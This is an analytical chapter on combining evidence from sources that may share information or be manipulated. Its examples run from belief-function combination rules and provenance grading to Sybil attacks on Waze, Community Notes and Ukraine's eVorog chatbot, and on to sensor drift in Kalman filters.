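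The cautious rule combines Dempster–Shafer masses from sources that may share evidence, without counting that evidence twice. In *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, Denœux (2007) breaks each source's masses into simple pieces of evidence. Each piece supports one set of answers and leaves a share *w* uncommitted, so a *w* of 1 means no evidence and a *w* near 0 means strong evidence. When two pieces support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies their values of *w*, while the cautious rule keeps the smaller value, which belongs to the stronger piece.

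Suppose two agencies have both read the same public post about the bridge, which has a *w* of 0.5. One agency also has an informant with a *w* of 0.4, so its combined *w* is 0.20 and its belief in a blockage is 0.80. The other has an informant with a *w* of 0.6, so its combined *w* is 0.30 and its belief is 0.70. Dempster's rule multiplies 0.20 by 0.30, which counts the post twice and gives a belief of 0.94. The cautious rule keeps the smaller *w*, 0.20, which gives a belief of 0.80. If the informants are independent, the correct combined *w* is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, which gives a belief of 0.88. The cautious rule counts the post only once, but it also leaves out the weaker informant.

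Despite its name, the cautious rule can put more belief on a single answer than the unnormalised form of Dempster's rule does. In one of Denœux's examples with three possible answers, the figures are 0.60 and 0.42. Some masses break down into a *w* above 1, which represents reasons not to believe an answer, and the cautious rule can discard those reasons when it takes the smaller *w*.

Denœux also compared the rules on a simulated classification task with ten measurements, nine of them correlated to varying degrees. The ordinary rule was more accurate when the measurements were independent, and the cautious rule was more accurate when they were correlated. *Adapting a Combination Rule to Non-Independent Information Sources* proposes learning the rule from training data instead of choosing between these two in advance. Learning the rule requires past cases with known answers.

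### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

Past cases can also show which sources copy. Shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying, because two careful observers will agree on the truth anyway. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence if there are many ways to be wrong.

Suppose two accounts each report which of ten bridges is blocked. Each is right 85% of the time, and when wrong is equally likely to name any of the other nine. The program compares the hypothesis that the accounts are independent with the hypothesis that the second copies the first 80% of the time.

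| Result for one day | Probability if independent | Probability if copying | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.7225 | 0.8245 | 1.14 |
| Both name the same wrong bridge | 0.0025 | 0.1205 | 48 |
| They name different bridges | 0.275 | 0.055 | 0.2 |

Over twenty days, the accounts might both be right sixteen times, make the same mistake twice and differ twice. Multiplying the ratios gives about 770 to 1 in favour of copying. If the program started with a probability of copying of 0.01, it should now raise it to 0.89. The eighteen days without a shared mistake would, on their own, favour independence by 3 to 1. The program can then discount the second account's agreement in the same way as for the reporter who had an even chance of repeating someone else. Shao and colleagues note that researchers who merge databases already infer dependence from the data and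 weight the sources' votes accordingly.

Using shared mistakes to detect copying requires knowing which answers were mistakes, and a program that takes the majority answer as the truth may mistake a copied error for a fact. The method is weaker for yes/no reports, which can be wrong in only one way. If both accounts are right 85% of the time, a shared mistake on a yes/no question is only 6.7 times as likely under complete copying as under independence. Sources can also make the same mistake without copying, for example because two bridges look alike. The convoy should still give their agreement less weight in that case, but it would be wrong to accuse anyone of copying.

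### Epistemic Sybil resistance

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many sources to gain weight. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the idea to evidence. A new report *Z* is an epistemic Sybil, relative to the reports *R* that a system already has, if

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0

Here Θ is the truth about the question, and *I* is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that anyone who already has *R* learns nothing more about the truth from *Z*. A translation or a detailed paraphrase can meet this condition, even if nobody intends to deceive. Another example is circular reporting between governments, in which a claim returns to its originator through an ally. A method of combining reports is resistant if adding such a report never changes its result.

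Bara proves that no method that uses only the reports can always be both resistant and correct. For example, a claim might have a prior probability of 0.50 and the support of two reports, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. The claim's probability is 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other, and 0.845 if they are independent. Since the reports look the same in both cases, any program must give the same answer, which will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them. For two public reports about the bridge, the correct figures are 0.25 and 0.50, so the answer will be off by at least 0.125 in one case. A program given the rate at which people copy can be right on average, but it still can't tell whether these particular reports are independent.

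Similar wording is an unreliable sign that reports share an origin. Bara had a small language model read fictional company memos and estimate revenue, then attached explanations in different styles to its estimates. A program grouped similar explanations to estimate how many memos lay behind four reports. Changing the style raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while changing the true number of memos from one to four raised it by only 0.04. The program could make two kinds of error, merging reports from different memos and splitting reports from the same memo, and at every similarity threshold at least one of these error rates was 84.6% or higher. Bara made the styles artificial to stress-test the method, so the result doesn't show how often it would fail on ordinary text.

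Ignoring every report after the first from a given origin would also be a mistake, because a single report may miss some of the information in the original evidence. Reports derived only from that evidence can't together contain more information about the truth than it does. If ten people read a blurred photograph of a depth gauge, averaging their readings reduces the error from individual misreadings but not the error from the blur. The effective-number formula applies exactly to a simple version of this case, in which ρ is the share of each reading's error variance that comes from the photograph.

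Bara tested this with more than 20,000 model calls. The revenue figure in each memo differed somewhat from the company's true revenue, and the model often made further errors when reading the memo. When a program combined the model's reports as if they were independent, its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. For a program that accounted for the shared memo, that figure was at least 85% in every condition. When each of 16 reports came from a different memo, both programs' intervals contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

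The better program still fell short of 95% because it assumed that the model made independent errors each time it read a memo, when the errors had a correlation of about 0.72. Allowing for this correlation brought the figure back to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation from separate data. On these figures, 32 readings of one memo were worth only about 1.2 independent reports. The test used one small model and one kind of synthetic document, so other models may repeat their errors more or less often.

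Provenance, the record of where a report came from, can supply information that the reports themselves lack. If an authenticated record shows that a report derives only from reports the convoy already has, and that nobody added information along the way, the convoy can ignore it. The record can also show that two reports share an origin, but it doesn't show how strong the resulting dependence is, so the program in Bara's test also needed the correlation.

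Provenance also cannot prove that sources are independent. The same weather may distort the readings of two sensors with separate records, and two documents may rely on a source that neither cites. An authentic record can still contain a false observation. A language model that paraphrases a report may add knowledge from its training, so a report recorded as a copy may contain information that the original lacks. If independent reports get more weight, people have a motive to hide a shared origin. Bara suggests using cryptographic proofs to show that two sources are separate without revealing who they are, but leaves open the problem of truthful provenance.

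### Provenance chains and hadith scholarship

Scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, faced a similar problem after his death in 632. As the chains of narrators grew longer, honest errors and fabrications spread through them. Scholars accepted a report only if it came with its full chain, the *isnād*, and they kept biographical records that graded each narrator's integrity and precision. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts their method for knowledge bases that AI agents compile from documents.

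In Raja's framework, a narrator is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, including a person, a text-extraction program or a particular version of a language model. Suppose a driver's report passes through an agency officer and a translation program before it reaches the convoy. The framework handles it in four steps:

1. **Record the whole chain.** If a step is missing, the claim can't rank above "weak".
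2. **Grade every transmitter.** The grades are reliable, acceptable, weak and rejected, with a separate grade for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade.
3. **Grade the chain by its weakest link.** If the driver and the officer are reliable but the translation program is weak, the chain is weak. A good model at the end can't restore a detail that an earlier program deleted.
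4. **Check the content separately.** A person reviews a claim from a reliable chain if it contradicts what the system already holds. The system quarantines any claim with a rejected transmitter in its chain.

Like the Admiralty Code, this scheme separates source from content, but it also shows the receiver every transmitter of the claim. That record matters most when a second report agrees. A claim can move up a grade only if another chain supports it and the two chains share no transmitter. At least one supporting chain must also meet a minimum grade, so weak chains can't raise the claim's grade on their own, however many there are. If a text message about the blockage went through the same translation program as the driver's report, it wouldn't count as independent support. Hadith scholars called a narrator on whom several chains converge a *madār*, or pivot, and treated the convergence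 as a reason to doubt the chains' independence.

Raja's software also checks whether two chains share a model family or an upstream source, but it would miss the connection between two textbooks that repeat the same traditional mistake. Weakest-link grading is also flawed because it doesn't account for a chain's length. If five transmitters each pass a claim on correctly 80% of the time and err independently, all five are correct only 33% of the time, yet the chain gets the same grade as one with a single such transmitter. Raja recognises part of this problem, noting that passing a claim twice through the same error-prone program is worse than passing it through once.

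Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Each claim passed through an extraction program and a language model, and Raja corrupted some claims by flipping signs, swapping digits or dropping the word "not". The system had to learn each transmitter's grade from audits.

| Transmitter | Designed fault rate | Grade the system learned |
|---|---|---|
| Newer extraction program | 1% | Reliable |
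| Better language model | 2% | Acceptable |
| Worse language model | 15% | Rejected in 49 of 50 cases, weak in one |
| Older extraction program | 18% | None |

The system quarantined all 4,057 test claims whose chains contained a rejected transmitter, 29% of the total. But it never graded the older extraction program, which had the highest fault rate. Raja explains that this program was too rare in the calibration data to reach the minimum number of audits in any of the five subjects. The explanation is puzzling because Raja also states that the test assigned extraction programs uniformly at random and that the older one was among the largest sources of faults.

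Whatever the cause in this test, separate grades for each subject make it easier for a bad transmitter to escape notice. Raja recommends tracking how much evidence supports each grade and treating a persistent lack of evidence as a risk. The convoy could also audit a minimum number of reports from every transmitter, instead of a fixed share of all reports, so that those that seldom report get enough checks.

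The test didn't establish whether the framework is better than simpler methods. The framework released only 4.8% of the claims, none of them corrupted, while a rival method that relied on confidence scores released 20% with an error rate of 15.1%. A fair comparison would require both to release the same share, but Raja couldn't get the framework above 4.8% because its content checker, which mostly compared words, marked most claims "unverifiable". The rival method also represented current practice poorly, because its confidence scores came from a formula unrelated to the corruption.

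The evidence for upgrades is similarly limited. In a separate test on two physics textbooks with different authors, the system upgraded a claim in all 104 cases where it found a match. The textbooks were good, but Raja had made the original chains weak by assigning a low grade to a transmitter. The test therefore shows that the system follows the upgrade rule, but not that upgraded claims are more likely to be true.

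## Crowdsourced reports and campaigns to falsify them

Anyone who can text the convoy about the bridge can also lie to it, and one person with enough phones or the right software can pass for a crowd. Bara's proof that no program can always separate copies from independent reports by reading them still applies, and here the sender is also choosing the wording to hide the link. Attacks on public reporting take four main forms:

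- In a false crowd, or Sybil attack, the many reporters are really one party.
- In patient reputation-building, an attacker's accounts behave honestly until the system trusts them, and then lie.
- In flooding, an attacker sends so many reports that nobody can find the true ones. The false reports don't have to be believable.
- In impersonation of the channel, an attacker copies the reporting service itself, so that honest people send their reports to the wrong place.

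### Ukraine's eVorog chatbot

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched eVorog ("e-Enemy") in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. Civilians use it to report Russian troops and equipment through the messaging app Telegram. The Economist's *How a chatbot has turned Ukrainian civilians into digital resistance fighters* (2023) describes most of the process:

1. The citizen proves their identity through Diia, the government's app for digital documents and public services.
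2. The chatbot asks what they saw, where and when. It also requests a photo or video where possible, according to AppleInsider's *Ukrainians using Telegram chatbot to track Russian troop movements & target attacks*.
3. The phone's satellite navigation confirms the location.
4. Intelligence officers process the report, which includes matching it with other sources.
5. The information goes into Delta, a military system that puts data from many sensors and sources on one digital map, as the German Marshall Fund's *How the War Makes Ukraine Leap Forward in Digitalization* explains.

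Matching protects against honest errors as well as lies. The Economist points out that attacking a site the enemy had already left would be wasteful, and attacking one occupied by civilians would be disastrous.

Most of the reports came early in the war. The total was 344,000 by the summer of 2022, according to Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports*, and more than 450,000 by December. Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army* gives a total of 663,000 in March 2025, and UNN's *People's Intelligence* gives 674,000 in June. These figures imply roughly 15,000 reports a week in the first months and about 850 a week in the spring of 2025.

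It isn't entirely clear whether the ministry's figure of 628,000 counts people or reports. *eVorog bot has already been used by 628 thousand Ukrainians* gives it as a number of people and adds that one of them had sent 347 reports, while UNN gave it in September 2024 as a number of messages. Both can't be right if one person sent 347 reports. The ministry's own wording, that Ukrainians had used the chatbot more than 628,000 times, suggests that it counts reports. The number of separate people matters because reports from the same person aren't independent of each other.

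Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister responsible for the service, said in a March 2025 interview that the Russians were "trying to hamper this". According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*, he added that "we know for sure that this is high-quality information" because users log in through Diia, which checks their identity. Rubryka's *'YeVoroh' chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025) quotes a weaker claim, that the login reduces the risk of fake information. This claim is easier to defend, because a login shows only whose account sent the report. The owner may be mistaken or working for Russia, or a soldier may have taken the phone. Neither account of the interview gives a figure for how many reports were false.

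The evidence that the reports are useful also comes mostly from officials. Fedorov said that a user in the Zaporizhzhia region had reported a Russian electronic-warfare unit and that Ukrainian forces destroyed it the next day. The Economist reports a similar case from September 2022, when residents of occupied Kherson reported a warehouse full of military vehicles and a strike destroyed it a day later. The timing is consistent with the strikes having relied on these reports, but the armed forces could also have learned of either target from a drone or a satellite. Ukraine has good reason not to publish the details, since confirming that it used a civilian's report could expose people in occupied areas to retaliation.

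Independent evidence indicates that pro-Russian groups fake local voices on Telegram. DFRLab's *Digital occupation* (2025) describes bot networks aimed at Ukraine's occupied territories. By 2023, a wider system of more than 600 channels had grown up there, some of them imitating local news. According to UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin Deploys AI Bots to Flood Telegram With Propaganda*, the bot networks included over 3,600 AI-driven accounts, which posted comments meant to suggest that residents supported the occupation. These groups have the means and the motive to invent witnesses. But posting a Telegram comment doesn't require the Diia login that eVorog does, so the investigation doesn't show that anyone has planted false reports in eVorog.

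### Fake copies of the chatbots

Ukrainian agencies describe impersonation in more detail than any other interference. In December 2024 the Security Service of Ukraine launched "Burn the FSB-man", a chatbot where people can report attempts by Russian agents to recruit them. Russia then began creating clones of it, according to the agency's *SSU warns how to avoid fake pages of Burn the FSB-man chatbot*. The agency told people to reach the chatbot only through official pages and to check its address for extra letters, symbols or underscores.

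A local-government notice, Chuguiv Gromada's *The enemy is cloning government chatbots*, reports six copies of eVorog. Some copies of government chatbots don't work, while others steal money or pass data to Russia. Detector Media's *Eight fake chats copying the official "Main Intelligence Bot"* reports eight copies of the military intelligence service's chatbot, aimed especially at people in occupied areas. These counts also come from Ukrainian officials but are more specific than the claims about eVorog's accuracy.

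No weighting formula can correct for an attack that diverts true reports to the enemy, because those reports never arrive. The senders may also have given the enemy their names and locations. If a fake copy of a convoy's phone number received half the messages about a bridge, the convoy would also give too much weight to a morning with few reports.

The Ukrainian government's remedy is Botchecker, a database where people can look up a chatbot before using it. About 100,000 people used it in three years. The check takes little effort, but people have to know about it and remember to do it every time, and an attacker can presumably make another copy easily.

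### False traffic jams

Navigation apps estimate traffic speeds from the phones of people on the road, so simulated phones can make an app report traffic that isn't there. In *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues used 15 simulated phones to fake a traffic jam on Waze. Waze told users that reports from higher-level users had more influence, so the researchers first had the phones simulate driving around a university campus at ordinary speeds for several hours to raise their levels.

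In the researchers' first attempts, Waze showed no jam when the phones stood still on the road or moved slowly, probably because it compares current speeds with earlier ones and campus traffic is always slow. They therefore sent the phones along the road at 70 km/h for 20 minutes, then slowed them to 8 and later 2 km/h with short stops. This time Waze displayed a jam and recommended a different route. The attack had falsified the road's normal speed as well as its current speed, a kind of reputation-building that a check on the accounts alone would miss.

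On an empty road, one simulated car is enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, got this result on all 18 roads they chose in five US states and British Columbia to confirm earlier tests in Texas. When they mixed slow and fast simulated cars, they found that Waze gave extra weight to the larger group. The speeds it displayed fitted this formula:

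speed shown = (speed of larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of smaller group) ÷ number of cars

Suppose three false cars travel at 5 mph and two real ones at 45 mph on a road where Waze reports a jam below 20 mph. The ordinary average is 21 mph, but the formula gives 11 mph, which is low enough for Waze to report a jam. With two false cars and three real ones, the formula gives 39 mph. Giving extra weight to the majority reduces the effect of a few odd readings, but it helps an attacker who can supply most of the readings.

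Creating a false majority took little effort or computing power. A simple script registered 1,000 accounts in a day, and one ordinary server ran 1,000 simulated cars using 11% of its memory and 2% of its processor. The simulated cars drove slowly along a remote Texas highway in the middle of the night, and the false traffic jam stayed on the map for the whole hour of the test.

Attackers could also report accidents and other hazards that didn't exist. Two drivers in a row had to mark a hazard as "not there" to remove it, so an attacker could keep it on the map by having another fake car confirm it now and then. Ben Sinai and colleagues point out that fake cars could also vote down true reports. Wang and colleagues found that false hazards on Waze also appeared on Google Maps, although false jams did not. A convoy that checked Google Maps to confirm a hazard on Waze might therefore have been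 reading the same false report twice.

Waze has changed since these tests. For example, an update in April 2016 greatly reduced the location data that the app collects. The studies show how such a system can fail, but the same attacks may not work now.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert faked a traffic jam on Google Maps. Ahlert (2020), in *Google Maps Hacks*, a text on the artist's website, describes how 99 second-hand smartphones in a handcart turned a green street red on the map. Weckert spent more than a year preparing and borrowed or rented the phones for a single day in Berlin, according to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020). Each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. Other people later repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

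All 99 phones were on the street, so they would have passed a check for physical presence. But they were moving together in one cart, not in 99 vehicles. The phones Google uses as earthquake sensors are informative partly because they are in different places and carried by different people.

Weckert's attack was also fragile. According to his account in Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), the jam appeared only while the cart was moving along an empty street. When one vehicle drove past at normal speed, Maps showed normal traffic. This suggests that Google's program, unlike the Waze formula, didn't simply follow the majority of phones. The evidence is weaker than the Waze studies because it rests on an artist's description of one performance, but a Google Maps engineer said publicly that he believed the trick was possible.

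### A flooded tip line

In 2024 a Utah law, HB 257, restricted which restrooms people could use in government buildings and required the state auditor to take complaints about government bodies that broke it. The auditor's online form opened on 1 May and received close to 10,000 complaints within about a week, while the office normally handles several hundred a year (Beal-Cvetko, 2024, *Auditor slams lawmakers over bathroom bill after receiving numerous 'frivolous' complaints*). The auditor, John Dougall, thought most of the new complaints were a form of protest against the law.

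By 22 May the Utah Office of the State Auditor had received over 12,000 complaints, of which it kept five for closer review, according to *State Auditor Provides Update for Screened HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024). Investigators could not substantiate the first four (*Office of the State Auditor Completes Investigation of Four HB 257-Related Complaints*, 2024) or the fifth (*Office of the State Auditor Completes Investigation of Two HB 257-Related Complaints*, 2024). A sixth complaint correctly alleged that part of the Capitol complex had no privacy plan for its bathrooms. Investigators found that neither of the two bodies that might be responsible had adopted one.

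Flooding mainly uses up reviewers' attention. At one minute each, 12,000 complaints take 200 hours to read, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. The Utah Office of the State Auditor deleted most submissions at the first screening, according to its *State Auditor Releases Sample of Frivolous HB 257-Related Complaints* (2024), and nobody can now tell whether any of those were genuine. It also switched off image uploads because some comments suggested that lewd photos would follow, which took away honest complainants' best way of supplying evidence.

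The flood of false complaints in Utah was easy to recognise because many senders were protesting and didn't try to be believed. Screening by content would work much less well against someone who used a language model to write 12,000 plausible complaints.

### Five reports about the bridge

Suppose five members of the public text the convoy that the bridge is blocked. If the convoy treats the reports as independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3⁵ = 243, and the probability of a blockage rises from 0.10 to 0.96.

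Now suppose there is a 30% chance that one party has planted all five reports, and would have done so whatever the state of the bridge. There are two ways for the five reports to arrive:

| Origin of the reports | Probability of five "blocked" reports if the bridge is blocked | Probability if it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.30 × 1 = 0.300 | 0.30 × 1 = 0.300 |
| Genuine | 0.70 × 0.60⁵ = 0.054 | 0.70 × 0.20⁵ = 0.0002 |
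| Total | 0.354 | 0.300 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.354 ÷ 0.300 = 1.18, and the probability of a blockage is only 0.12. The reports provide almost no evidence that the bridge is blocked, but they raise the probability that someone planted them from 0.30 to 0.98, because five genuine reporters would all say "blocked" on only 8% of days when the bridge is blocked and hardly ever when it is open.

An attacker who wants the convoy to take a detour has no need to act when the bridge is blocked. If the 30% chance of a campaign applies only on days when the bridge is open, the five reports have a probability of 0.60⁵ = 0.078 if it is blocked and 0.300 if it is open. The likelihood ratio is 0.26, so the reports become evidence that the bridge is open, and the probability of a blockage falls to 0.03. Relying on this would be risky, because an attacker who knew that the convoy reasoned this way could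 send the same reports when the bridge was blocked.

There is a general limit on what reports from such a channel can prove. Let *f* be the chance of a campaign that ignores the truth and always produces the reports received. Let *p* be the probability that genuine reporters would send those reports if the claim is true, and *q* the probability if it is false. Then

likelihood ratio = [*f* + (1 − *f*)*p*] ÷ [*f* + (1 − *f*)*q*]

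The numerator is at most *f* + (1 − *f*) = 1, because *p* can't exceed 1, and the denominator is at least *f*, because *q* can't be negative. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 1/*f*, however many reports arrive.

| Chance of a campaign (*f*) | Cap on the likelihood ratio | Highest probability of a blockage that any number of reports could justify | Probability after five "blocked" reports |
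|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Approaches 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Even a 1% chance of a campaign halves the probability of a blockage after five reports. To be 90% sure of a blockage from public reports alone, the convoy needs a likelihood ratio of 81, so the chance of a campaign must be below about 1.2%. More reports of the same kind can even weaken the evidence. If the chance of a campaign, *f*, is 0.30, two "blocked" reports out of two have a likelihood ratio of 1.7, but ten out of ten have a ratio of only 1.01, because a campaign is much more likely than real witnesses to produce ten unanimous reports.

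The cap applies only to reports that the campaign can affect. If the attacker can't affect the camera, a "blocked" output still multiplies the odds by 18. The camera alone gives a probability of 0.67, and adding the five suspect reports raises it to 0.70.

The convoy has to estimate *f*, and the past frequency of false reports is a poor guide. A road with no history of false reports may get them as soon as someone has a strong reason to stop a convoy.

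### Identity checks, physical presence and limits per cluster

Defences help mainly by lowering *f*. Suppose an identity check reduces the chance of a campaign from 30% to 1% but deters three of the five reporters. Two "blocked" reports from verified people give a 0.45 probability that the route is blocked, while five from unverified people gave 0.12. The convoy benefits, but people who can't or won't register can no longer contribute reports.

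The protection depends on how much an identity costs. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a phone-verified account costs about $3 a month to maintain. Diia logins should be much harder to buy in bulk, because each one is tied to a person in the government's records.

The main drawback for honest reporters is the danger of being identified. The Economist notes that if Russian intelligence obtained identifying data about eVorog's users, it might be a "death sentence" for informants. A large leak of Ukrainian driving-licence data in 2020 made this risk more credible, although officials denied that the leak was linked to Diia. Fedorov says the information is depersonalised, which reduces the risk only if nobody can reverse the process.

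Requiring evidence of physical presence forces an attacker to go to the scene or send equipment there. A phone's coordinates are weak evidence, since both teams of Waze researchers fed the app false coordinates. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggest comparing the coordinates with the location of the mobile antenna that carries the signal. An attacker would then need SIM cards and equipment near the target. However, the mobile carrier might charge for each check, and an honest person who reports a blockage after driving home would fail the check.

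Wang and colleagues propose a different test, based on encounters between phones. When two cars pass, the server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and the other proves that it is nearby by returning the code. In road tests this worked 98% of the time within 80 metres. Over months the encounters form a network. Simulated phones are not on the road, so their encounters with one another are fabricated, and they form a group with few links to real drivers. A program can search for such groups starting from a few trusted locations.

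In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones, an attacker linked all the false accounts to the network through one physical phone. The program ranked a randomly chosen false account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to reduce this rate to 50%, which is no better than chance. Small groups were harder to find, and the rate was 90% with 20 false accounts. An attacker who needs only five reports about a bridge could use five real phones instead of false accounts. Honest users give up some battery life and, more seriously, a record of whom they have been near. Drivers who seldom meet other users may also look suspicious.

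A per-cluster limit caps the weight of any group of accounts that seem to belong together, for example because they joined on the same day or use the same internet address. All 1,000 false cars in Texas used one address, so even a crude limit would have forced the attacker to spread them out. If the convoy counts a cluster of five "blocked" reports as one, the probability of a blockage is 0.25 instead of 0.96. To raise it back to 0.96, an attacker must maintain five accounts that look unrelated. But five neighbours who all signed up after the same radio appeal would also count as one witness.

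A limit on reports per account is easier to evade. Waze restricted how many reports one user could send in a short time, but Ben Sinai and colleagues got around this by logging in as another user. A strict limit would also penalise honest people who report unusually often, who might include the eVorog user with 347 reports.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, so a simple majority isn't enough. Meta uses a similar method.

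The core program explains each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The program estimates all of these from the ratings. The positions lie on a single line, which usually corresponds to political orientation. If thousands of people on one side like a note and those on the other side don't, the program attributes most of the support to the note's slant. If both sides like it, slant can't explain the ratings, so the estimate of helpfulness rises. X usually publishes a note when that estimate reaches 0.40.

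An attacker can fake this kind of agreement, because the program infers an account's position from its past ratings. Selvam and colleagues simulated such an attack using real data from X. They assigned each of 100 fake accounts a viewpoint and had it rate 100 existing notes accordingly, which spread the accounts widely along the line. Accounts at different positions could then all rate a target note as helpful. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could pass the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. Using ten accounts would cost about $30 per note.

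The arithmetic also has a weakness that can let a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. With the raters' own figures held fixed, the program in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, plotted against the raters' positions, and takes the line's height at the centre as the note's helpfulness. If everyone who likes a note is moderately far to one side, a "not helpful" rating from someone even further to that side can tilt the line so that it is higher at the centre.

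X has other safeguards that the simulation left out, such as a search for accounts that often rate the same notes. It has also added a defence based on this research. X recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and doesn't publish the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask. The researchers used a formula to estimate that if X asked a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts. The estimate doesn't come from a trial against real attackers, and several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

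Suppressing a true note is probably easier than promoting a false one. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published program on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they recognised as helpful, none of the genuinely helpful notes was published. The program filters out raters who often disagree with the consensus, but at that share the bad raters had shifted the consensus itself. In Berti-Equille's test, weak language models were in the majority and misled Dawid–Skene in much the same way.

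The strict standard delays honest contributors' work and wastes some of it. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of notes from 2021 to early 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). This should speed up publication, but it may also give each false rating more influence.

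A convoy can't wait 26 hours to learn about a bridge, but it could apply the same idea to two communities that rarely repeat each other's claims. If each has an independent 30% chance of a campaign, the caps on their likelihood ratios multiply, giving a cap of 11 for both, up from 3.3 for one. The highest probability of a blockage that their reports could justify then rises from 0.27 to 0.55. This extra evidence is unavailable where only one of the communities lives near the bridge. The cap falls back to 3.3 if a single attacker can pose as members of both, as the false accounts did in the Community Notes simulation.

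## Sensors that drift, fail or are deceived

The convoy's camera limits the harm from planted public reports, but only while it works. An instrument can be noisy, drift out of adjustment, break, or pick up a false signal that someone transmits on purpose. Noise is the easiest of these problems to handle, because a program can allow for it exactly if the size of the noise is known.

### Weighting by inverse variance

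Suppose two gauges measure a river's level at a bridge. Gauge A, the more precise one, reads 2.0 m, and gauge B reads 2.6 m. Each gauge's standard deviation gives the typical size of its errors, and its variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the two gauges' errors are independent and average zero, the most precise weighted average weights each reading by 1 divided by its gauge's variance.

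| Gauge | Reading | Standard deviation | Variance | 1 ÷ variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 m | 0.1 m | 0.01 | 100 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.09 | 11.1 | 0.1 |

The fused level is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 2.06 m. A's errors are a third the size of B's, so A gets nine times the weight, because the formula squares the error sizes. The fused variance is 1 ÷ 111.1 = 0.009, a standard deviation of 0.095 m, so adding B hardly improves on A alone.

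The formula uses only the variances, so it would give the same 0.095 m whether the gauges agreed perfectly or differed by 5 m. A program has to check separately whether the readings are compatible. The gap between two working gauges has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32 m, so the 0.6 m gap here is 1.9 standard deviations. Working gauges would differ by at least that much about 6% of the time. If A is broken and the river is at 2.6 m, the fused level is 0.54 m too low.

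### The Kalman filter and its gate

The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm in navigation and tracking, applies the same weighting over time. It combines each new reading with a forecast based on the earlier ones:

1. **Forecast:** Move the last estimate forward using a model of how the river changes, and increase its variance to cover what the model can't predict.
2. **Gate:** Compare the new reading with the forecast, and reject the reading if the gap is too large.
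3. **Update:** Move the estimate towards an accepted reading by a fraction called the gain, which is the forecast's variance divided by the sum of the forecast's and the reading's variances.

If the forecast is 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and gauge B reads 2.6 m, the gain is 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.1 and the new estimate is 2.06 m, as before. A 95% gate accepts a reading if its gap from the forecast is at most 1.96 times the gap's standard deviation, or 0.62 m here, so this reading passes by 2 cm. A reading of 2.7 m would have been rejected, leaving the estimate at 2.0 m.

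A gate rejects readings far from the forecast, whether the sensor is faulty or the river has really changed. Suppose the river's level typically changes by 0.1 m an hour and the convoy has only gauge B. After many hourly readings, the gain settles at 0.28 and the gate at 0.69 m either side of the forecast. If a flash flood then raised the river by 2 m, the filter would probably reject correct readings for more than a day. Designers can avoid this by restarting the filter after several rejections in a row, but the filter would then also accept readings from a broken gauge that keeps giving the same wrong value.

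Errors that grow slowly usually pass the gate. If gauge B drifts upwards by 2 cm an hour, the estimate rises with it, and the readings average only 7 cm above the forecast. The gate rejects about 5.5% of them, compared with 5% from a gauge that works properly. After 100 hours the estimate is almost 2 m too high. The filter still reports a standard deviation of 0.16 m, because it calculates this from the variances the designer entered, not from the readings.

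A deceiver who controls the readings and knows the settings can work much faster by placing each reading just inside the gate, which moves the estimate by 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.19 m an hour. After ten hours the estimate is nearly 2 m wrong, and the filter has rejected none of the readings.

The best protection is a second instrument that doesn't share the fault. With gauge A still working, B's drift would push the average gap between them past 0.62 m after 31 hours. Averaging the gaps between B's readings and the forecasts could also reveal a drift, but the average would take about 100 hours to stand out from the noise.

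### Voting among redundant sensors

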